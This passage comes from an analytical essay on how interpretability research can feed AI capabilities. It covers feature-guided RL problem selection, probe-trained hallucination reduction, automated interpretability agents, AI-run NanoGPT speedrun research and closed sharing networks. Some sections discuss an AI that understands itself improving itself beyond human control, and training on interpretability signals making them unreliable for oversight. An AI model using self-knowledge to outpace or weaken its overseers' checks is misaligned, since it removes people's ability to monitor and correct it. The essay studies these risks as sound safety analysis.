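The smaller model needed 42% fewer steps than with ordinary RL, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7 for this stage of training. Compared with the most accurate rival method, the gain was about 1.5 for the smaller model and only 1.1 for the larger one. Comparisons with rival methods give a better estimate of the counterfactual gain, since a developer who ignored sparse autoencoders could have used one of those methods instead. Part of the accuracy gain also comes from AIME, a test with only 30 problems. Without it, the improvement over ordinary RL falls to 2.4 points for the smaller model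 and 0.9 for the larger.

A saving in RL is also smaller as a share of a model's total training compute. If RL used 20% of the total, cutting RL steps by 42% would reduce the total by about 8%.

Jing and colleagues also compared raw activations and gradients with versions split into features by a sparse autoencoder, and the features gave better results. On the smaller model, selecting problems by raw gradients gave 50.8%, compared with 52.4% for gradients split into features. For ordering problems, raw activations gave 50.3% and features 52.5%.

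The method scores higher on generality than the features it uses. Each feature is specific to one place in one model, but the method produces an ordered list of problems that a developer can use to train a different model. Jing and colleagues built their list with two models of under two billion parameters and used it to train a model with seven billion.

Other attempts to select data this way have had mixed results. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used a Google model's features to pick 100 examples from datasets of instructions and answers, then trained two other models on them. According to an AI judge, one of these models, Qwen 3 8B, gave better answers after training on the selected examples than after training on the full dataset, winning 13.7% of comparisons instead of 12.2%. On general benchmarks, it scored 41.2 with the selected examples, 42.6 with the full dataset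 and 40.8 with 100 random examples. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly worse on the benchmarks with the selected examples than with random ones. The method saves a great deal of fine-tuning compute, but the model scores lower on these benchmarks than it does after full training.

*CircuitSeer* (2025) relies on a more intuitive idea, that the best examples are those that engage the attention heads involved in reasoning, and reports better mathematics results from fine-tuning on them. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea for RL in 58 training runs and found that it did not hold. They switched off each head in a 7-billion-parameter model and identified 46 that mattered more for hard problems than for trivial arithmetic. Compared with random selection, training on the problems that least engaged these heads raised scores by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three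 tests of medium difficulty, but lowered AIME scores by 1.6 points. The problems that most engaged them helped less.

Selecting problems using 46 random heads gave average scores similar to selecting problems that highly engaged the identified heads, though the scores from random heads varied more between runs. The method made no detectable difference when all the candidate problems were Olympiad-type, and a different selection worked best for a smaller model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that gains like those of Jing and colleagues will depend on the model and the pool of problems.

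Researchers can also use internal signals to decide which parts of an answer deserve credit. RL usually gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, although a few may have determined the outcome. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for influential tokens by measuring how much attention each one receives from later tokens, using attention heads that draw on distant earlier text. They replaced single tokens in answers to 70 mathematics problems. In 87% of trials, replacing a high-influence token changed the rest of the answer more than replacing a low-influence one. Giving extra credit to high-influence tokens, and to the tokens that introduce them, brought consistent gains on reasoning tests. The work came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, so a company that trains leading models is already involved.

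### What its supporters expect

McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn from fewer examples and gain much more from the same compute. One reason given is that richer feedback carries more information. A reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. Naming one feature to suppress out of 65,536 carries up to 16 bits, and a written comment can carry many more. Ordinary training discards most of what an expert could say about an answer, whereas intentional design would use it to change particular parts of the model. McGrath also argues that training now spends some of its effort teaching models things nobody wants them to learn.

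Goodfire's hallucination experiment does not test the argument about written feedback, because its probes still give each correction a single number. Jing and colleagues provide some evidence for faster learning, but they chose which problems to train on, not what the model learned from each. McGrath himself says current techniques are limited to fairly simple behaviours.

If McGrath's predictions are right, intentional design is capability research as well as safety research. He says that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence. Its stated goal is to extract knowledge from specialised scientific models, and it wants to speed up alignment techniques because other companies seem to be racing towards superintelligence. But capability-enhancement risk depends on what other developers would do with the same techniques as well as on Goodfire's plans, and a method that gave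 a much better return on compute would interest all of them.

In 2023, Nanda expected interpretability-assisted training to help both capabilities and alignment, and thought it worth practising. Later results suggest that one project need not do both. Jing and colleagues improved a model's mathematics without trying to make it safer, while Bhalla and colleagues made models refuse harmful requests more often without making them better at general tasks. Both groups used sparse-autoencoder features to change post-training, but they used the features to find different things, a difference the second criterion does not cover.

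Critics on the forum LessWrong mainly object that training on interpretability signals may make the signals unreliable for checking the model. This is a different harm from making the model more capable.

### Whether a more reliable model is a more capable one

The rank of the hallucination work depends on whether reliability counts as capability. Gemma's scores on general benchmarks did not improve. But if a capability gain means a better score with the same resources, the training produced one, because the new weights make 10% fewer false claims when run without the probes. Prasad and colleagues checked that the model had not simply become more cautious. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini picked its answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time.

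Reducing errors matters most in long tasks, such as one where an AI agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and any error ruins the result.

| Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.9% (10% fewer errors) | 40% |
| 0.42% (58% fewer errors) | 66% |

On a test of single steps, the larger improvement would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.58%, which is easy to overlook. Flat benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a more reliable model is no more capable. The example overstates the effect for agents that can notice and fix their own errors.

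The risk of making a model more capable also depends on how it becomes reliable. Of the false claims that the probes caught, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. A correction gives the user a fact that the original answer lacked, while a retraction only warns the user not to rely on the claim. That warning is useful to someone who can look the fact up, but it does not help the model answer the question.

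Gains in factual accuracy are difficult to convert into training compute, because the original model might never have reached the same accuracy with more compute. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which RL often increased hallucinations, and one in which longer reasoning at inference did not reliably make answers more accurate. If extra compute does not improve factual accuracy, a small gain in accuracy could matter more than any estimate of the compute saved would suggest.

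Fewer factual errors should count as a capability gain, though only a small part of Gemma's improvement lasts without the probes. Refusing harmful requests or using less bold text should not count as one, because neither lets the model do anything new. By this standard, Bhalla and colleagues' corrections rank low in risk even though they change the weights, and the hallucination result ranks somewhat higher.

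Taking rewards from probes could rank higher still. RL has worked best where answers are easy to check, and a probe can make it easier to check other qualities that a model represents internally. Prasad and colleagues suggest using probe rewards to make code and reasoning shorter without hurting performance, which would reduce the compute needed for each answer. However, a feature that can be read from a model does not always make a useful reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports an experiment with Octo-Base, a model that controls robots. Sparse autoencoder features were associated with success, but choosing actions that scored much higher on them did not make the robot succeed more often.

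## Who can act on a finding

In the training experiments above, people chose which signals to read from a model and how to use them. AI agents can now do parts of this work, such as labeling features, designing experiments and running training sweeps. The third criterion, who can act, therefore has to cover AI systems as well as people and companies.

### How AI systems explain other models

Checking features by hand takes too long. At five minutes each, the 65,536 features in Galichin and colleagues' sparse autoencoder would keep one person busy for about 5,500 hours. Automated interpretability gives the job to language models. Barez and colleagues set out the usual pipeline, which largely follows a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023:

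1. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features.
2. A language model reads texts that strongly activate one feature and proposes what the feature responds to.
3. Another language model uses only this explanation to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

In this invented example, two explanations compete for the same feature.

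| New text | Real activation | Predicted from "Python code that reads or writes files" | Predicted from "Python code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python code that sorts a list | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Python code that opens a file | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Python code that saves an image | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The first explanation scores 0.95 and the second 0.52, so the pipeline would keep the first.

The 2023 project applied the last two steps to single neurons. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more.

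A good score means that an explanation predicts when a feature is active, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the feature. Finding that out requires intervening on the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes two ways of using a language model for this. In the simpler one, software runs a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 reads the results and describes each component's role in a single pass. In the other, a research agent analyses each component itself.

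*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations and writes prompts to test them. The agent also looks for new features by writing sets of prompts and finding which features best separate them. On Google's Gemma-2 models, its explanations were better than single-pass labels, which is a gain in explanation quality rather than model performance.

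### Findings that an AI can use on itself

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and Mckernon argue against making AI interpretable to AI, because the better an AI system understands itself, the more easily it can improve itself, and such a system could soon outpace human control. They expected readers to object that nobody would give an AI the necessary tools. They replied that people already used AI to optimise AI, and had already used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. They thought that if a later model could explain its own neurons and write code as well as GPT-4, it might improve rapidly.

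The GPT-4 example supports only part of this. GPT-4 was used to study a much smaller and older model, and most of its explanations were poor. Even good explanations might not have been enough to improve the model, because an engineer who knows that a feature responds to Python code that handles files still doesn't know how to make the model better at programming.

Jing and colleagues' work on choosing training problems is better evidence for the argument. They used features to build a list of problems that shortened reinforcement learning, so analyzing the model's internals did lead to a stronger model. People designed the method, but its steps are ordinary programming that an agent could probably carry out today.

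Findings for people are also hard to separate from findings for AI, because an explanation in plain English is useful to both. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan warned that future models would probably browse the internet and read research on how they work, and doubted that any filter would block all of it. Because agents can read nearly everything the field publishes, Shovelain and Mckernon's distinction does little to separate one research area from another.

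Some researchers write specifically for AI readers. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites programs that make numerical predictions from tables, trying to make them both accurate and easy for a language model to understand. The researchers test how understandable a program is by having a language model answer quantitative questions about it after reading only its printed summary. This work makes programs interpretable to AI, but the programs are small statistical models, and understanding them would not help a language model improve itself.

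Barez and colleagues point out that the self-improvement loop may reinforce its own errors if automated interpretability helps to improve a model and that model then does the interpreting. Interpretability scores could rise even if understanding did not improve. This would be bad for safety and would also make self-improvement through interpretability less effective. A developer could catch some of the errors by checking whether the model also did better on ordinary tests.

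### What AI-run research has improved

AI agents have improved models mainly by trying many changes. Much of the public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43.

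METR attributes about 21x of the 31x to shallow or moderate ideas, such as switching to a new software library or changing a setting. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or libraries gave 6.7x, techniques they adapted gave 3.0x, and new inventions gave 1.6x. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, but thought they looked much like a random selection of recent human records. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

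In another track of the speedrun, entrants try to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI research agents, describes two weeks in which agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but to keep improving they needed the records that people were publishing at the same time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

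In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the best result for each model, and some of these results appear below.

| Model | Training steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
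| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Fable 5's result is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2, if each step takes as much computation as before. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the better models ran more careful experiments. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned under an earlier recipe. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

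AI systems have also searched for new architectures. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, the family that includes the main layer in Kimi K3. The paper reports that 105 of the resulting designs were state of the art. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times as large as Mamba2's. METR (2026) cautions that the size of such contributions is hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes.

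In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model's designs improved quickly and then stopped improving. The researchers then had the model divide its design into interchangeable parts, and a conventional search over their combinations found a better one. Language models may therefore be most useful for choosing where to search.

Some agents in Prime Intellect's August test tried to understand what they were changing. DeepSeek V4 Pro simulated random gradients to compare several rules for rescaling them, and found that its first target was mathematically impossible. Kimi K3 retuned the coefficients in one step of the optimiser, tested them in training, and revised its hypothesis when the theoretically cleaner version did worse.

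These agents analysed the training algorithm. None of them studied the features or circuits of a trained network and then used what it learned to improve the network. No one seems to have documented the full loop that Shovelain and Mckernon worry about yet, although agents have carried out each half separately.

### What agents are still bad at

Agents' general research skills suggest which findings they could use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on the skills that matter for AI research. METR rates models partly by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this time doubled every four months in METR's original results and that some abilities are still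 improving exponentially.

Models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Even so, the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of its employees. In an earlier round, which included planning research projects, the two leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

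An agent that combines existing ideas and searches well, like the best ones in Prime Intellect's tests, could still make good use of other people's interpretability research. It could take the analysis of attention heads that do nothing, try a gate in each possible position, and keep the best one. It would be less likely to read a theory of superposition and see that it implied a new kind of architecture. For now, the possibility that AI agents will use a finding should raise its risk grade more if the next step is a search with a measurable goal than if the finding is a foundational insight. This may change soon because models are improving quickly.

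### How cheap search changes the value of a finding

Automated search that takes few resources affects two criteria in opposite ways. It lets more developers use a finding, which makes the finding more valuable. But it also lets them find more improvements without interpretability, which lowers the counterfactual gain from the finding.

Finding A in the invented example near the start shows how these effects combine. It saved 5% of training compute on 60% of models. Ten developers, each spending $100 million a month, could use it for six months before tuning matched that saving, so it was worth $180 million.

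| Effect of AI agents | Monthly training budget of all users | Head start over tuning | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 6 months | $180 million |
| Ten more large developers can use A, and tuning is twice as fast | $2 billion | 3 months | $180 million |
| Ten small developers with $10 million a month can use A, and tuning is twice as fast | $1.1 billion | 3 months | $99 million |
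| Ten more large developers can use A, but tuning is no faster | $2 billion | 6 months | $360 million |

Tuning twice as fast is a realistic assumption for at least one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

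The last row is the worrying one, and it covers findings that small-scale experiments would miss. An agent can run thousands of short experiments on a small model, but METR warns that the results may not carry over to models a thousand times as large. Some do, such as the Muon optimiser, which a human contributor invented for the speedrun and which was later used in Kimi K2. But some of the benefits of the attention gate ("Attention sinks and whether tuning would have found the fix") appeared only in runs of a trillion tokens or more, and few developers can afford to search at that scale, with or without agents. Agents would still help many of the developers who can't afford that search to implement the gate once they knew about it.

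When search takes little compute, findings that benefit small models should therefore get a lower grade, and findings that benefit only large models may get a higher one.

The cost of human tuning also indicates how easily developers can replace a small finding. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1% improvement in the speedrun took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, although METR calls the figure very uncertain. By that estimate, an interpretability result that made training 5% faster would replace about 80 hours of tuning. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an explanation could help most by ruling some of those out.

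### What a human user needs

Findings also differ in what they demand of people. The cases so far fall roughly into three grades.

| What the user needs | Findings | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop | The mechanism for modular addition; the simplest recall tests | Almost any researcher or student |
| Open weights and a few graphics chips | Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders | University groups and small companies |
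| A large training run | Attention gates, learned sinks, Engram and Kimi Delta Attention | Developers of large models |

Compute requirements can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Galichin and colleagues' sparse autoencoder, at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, would take 14 hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, at about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, would take 190 years on the same chip, or a week on 10,000 of them.

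Open weights matter because probing and steering require access to activations, which companies that sell only a model's answers do not provide, so a university group can steer Llama but not Claude. Only the company's own staff and anyone it gives access to can use a finding about internals on the most capable closed models.

More groups can use a finding that is easy to apply, but 1,000 groups that each spend $10,000 a month on training spend $10 million in total, a tenth of what one developer with a monthly budget of $100 million can spend. If the largest developers can use a finding, the difficulty of applying it is only weak evidence that its risk is low.

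The resources needed to discover something are also a poor guide to the resources needed to use it. Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer transformers, and engineers used the result to design models with billions of parameters. Engram came from a large developer, DeepSeek, but by March 2026 a speedrun contributor had combined ideas from it with an older hashing technique to set a record on eight chips.

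In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it. They argue that a publication helps only if those people would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and can absorb and apply it. The first condition corresponds to counterfactual gain and the second to who can act on a finding.

Their second condition offers less protection here than it does against misuse. A criminal who reads a technical paper may lack the skill, attention or equipment to use it. The developers most likely to turn an interpretability result into a stronger model employ many people who read such papers as part of their job, and they have the chips to test the findings. The difficulty of using a result therefore mainly stops people who would have added least to capabilities.

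AI is also making research easier to absorb. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat assistant that runs interpretability tools. A user uploads a model and asks a question in ordinary language, and the assistant chooses the tool and explains the result. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) measures more directly how well AI agents absorb research. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code for one NanoGPT record and has to reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints. The agents tested in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. A year later, the agents in Prime Intellect's test combined many known methods without looking anything up, although they may have learned about those methods in training.

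### Sharing findings within a closed group

If the danger of a finding depends on who uses it, one response is to limit who can use it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities.

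Soares supported interpretability research and did not want to close the field immediately. He guessed that the field was not yet near insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the field became good enough to matter, researchers would come across serious capability improvements before they made AI safe, and would need to work privately before then. He thought it much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

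One commenter replied that Soares saw interpretability as a search for insights, whereas much of it is tool-building. Tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things, as happened with deep learning libraries. The commenter accepted that open interpretability tools would probably speed up capabilities, but he preferred a world in which, after five years, capabilities were six months further ahead and everyone could look inside their models.

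Nanda opposed secrecy for a similar reason. In his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he said he wanted a large field with many academics, which meant accepting people who were excited about capabilities. Another commenter on Soares's post worried that if cautious researchers hold back their results, the fastest progress may come from teams that share everything and assume that more capable systems will align themselves.

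A closed network can also leak. If it had 50 members and each had a 2% chance of leaking a given finding in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%. Bushnaq pointed out that alignment organisations had little infrastructure for exchanging sensitive results. He suggested starting early with non-disclosure agreements, relying only on honour if necessary. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a milder version, in which researchers choose an audience to suit each finding: a trusted circle, an alignment forum, a public preprint or a conference. An audience is hard to control, though. In their own example, Nanda's modular addition work spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

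Soares and the first commenter are probably both right, but about different findings. Secrecy would do the most harm for a tool such as a library for training sparse autoencoders, which needs many users and is unlikely to suggest a new architecture by itself. It would do less harm for an insight that a few people can understand and check, and Hobbhahn and Chan considered such insights the riskiest. But secrecy gains little time when others would soon find the same thing. At least four groups published some version of the attention sink finding or a remedy for it in 2023, so a network that kept its own version private would have gained very little time. If agents make rediscovery faster, secrecy will gain even less.

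### Interpretability teams inside frontier companies

Frontier companies employ many of the people who study models' internals, and a promise not to advance capabilities would be hardest to keep there. Little is public about how these researchers' findings reach the people who train models. Some published cases suggest that the two groups may not be separate. The teams that designed DeepSeek's Engram and Qwen's attention gate also analysed the internals of the models they were changing.

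Companies with a separate interpretability team publish what the team found and sometimes how it helped with safety testing, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rarely publish what the team told colleagues about training. It would help to know whether training staff can read the team's internal reports, whether anyone first reviews findings for their effect on capabilities, and how often a finding has changed a training run.

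METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why outsiders may not find out what an AI developer knows. Anthropic allowed METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment shows that Anthropic holds unpublished knowledge that it thinks competitors could use, though the assessment is not specifically about interpretability.

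Casper thought that work too risky to publish was often best avoided, and that anyone who did it should have no stake in the potential profits. Staff who own shares in their employer would not meet that condition. Confining a finding to a frontier company may keep it from competitors, but it leaves the finding with people who have the compute to use it and a financial reason to do so.
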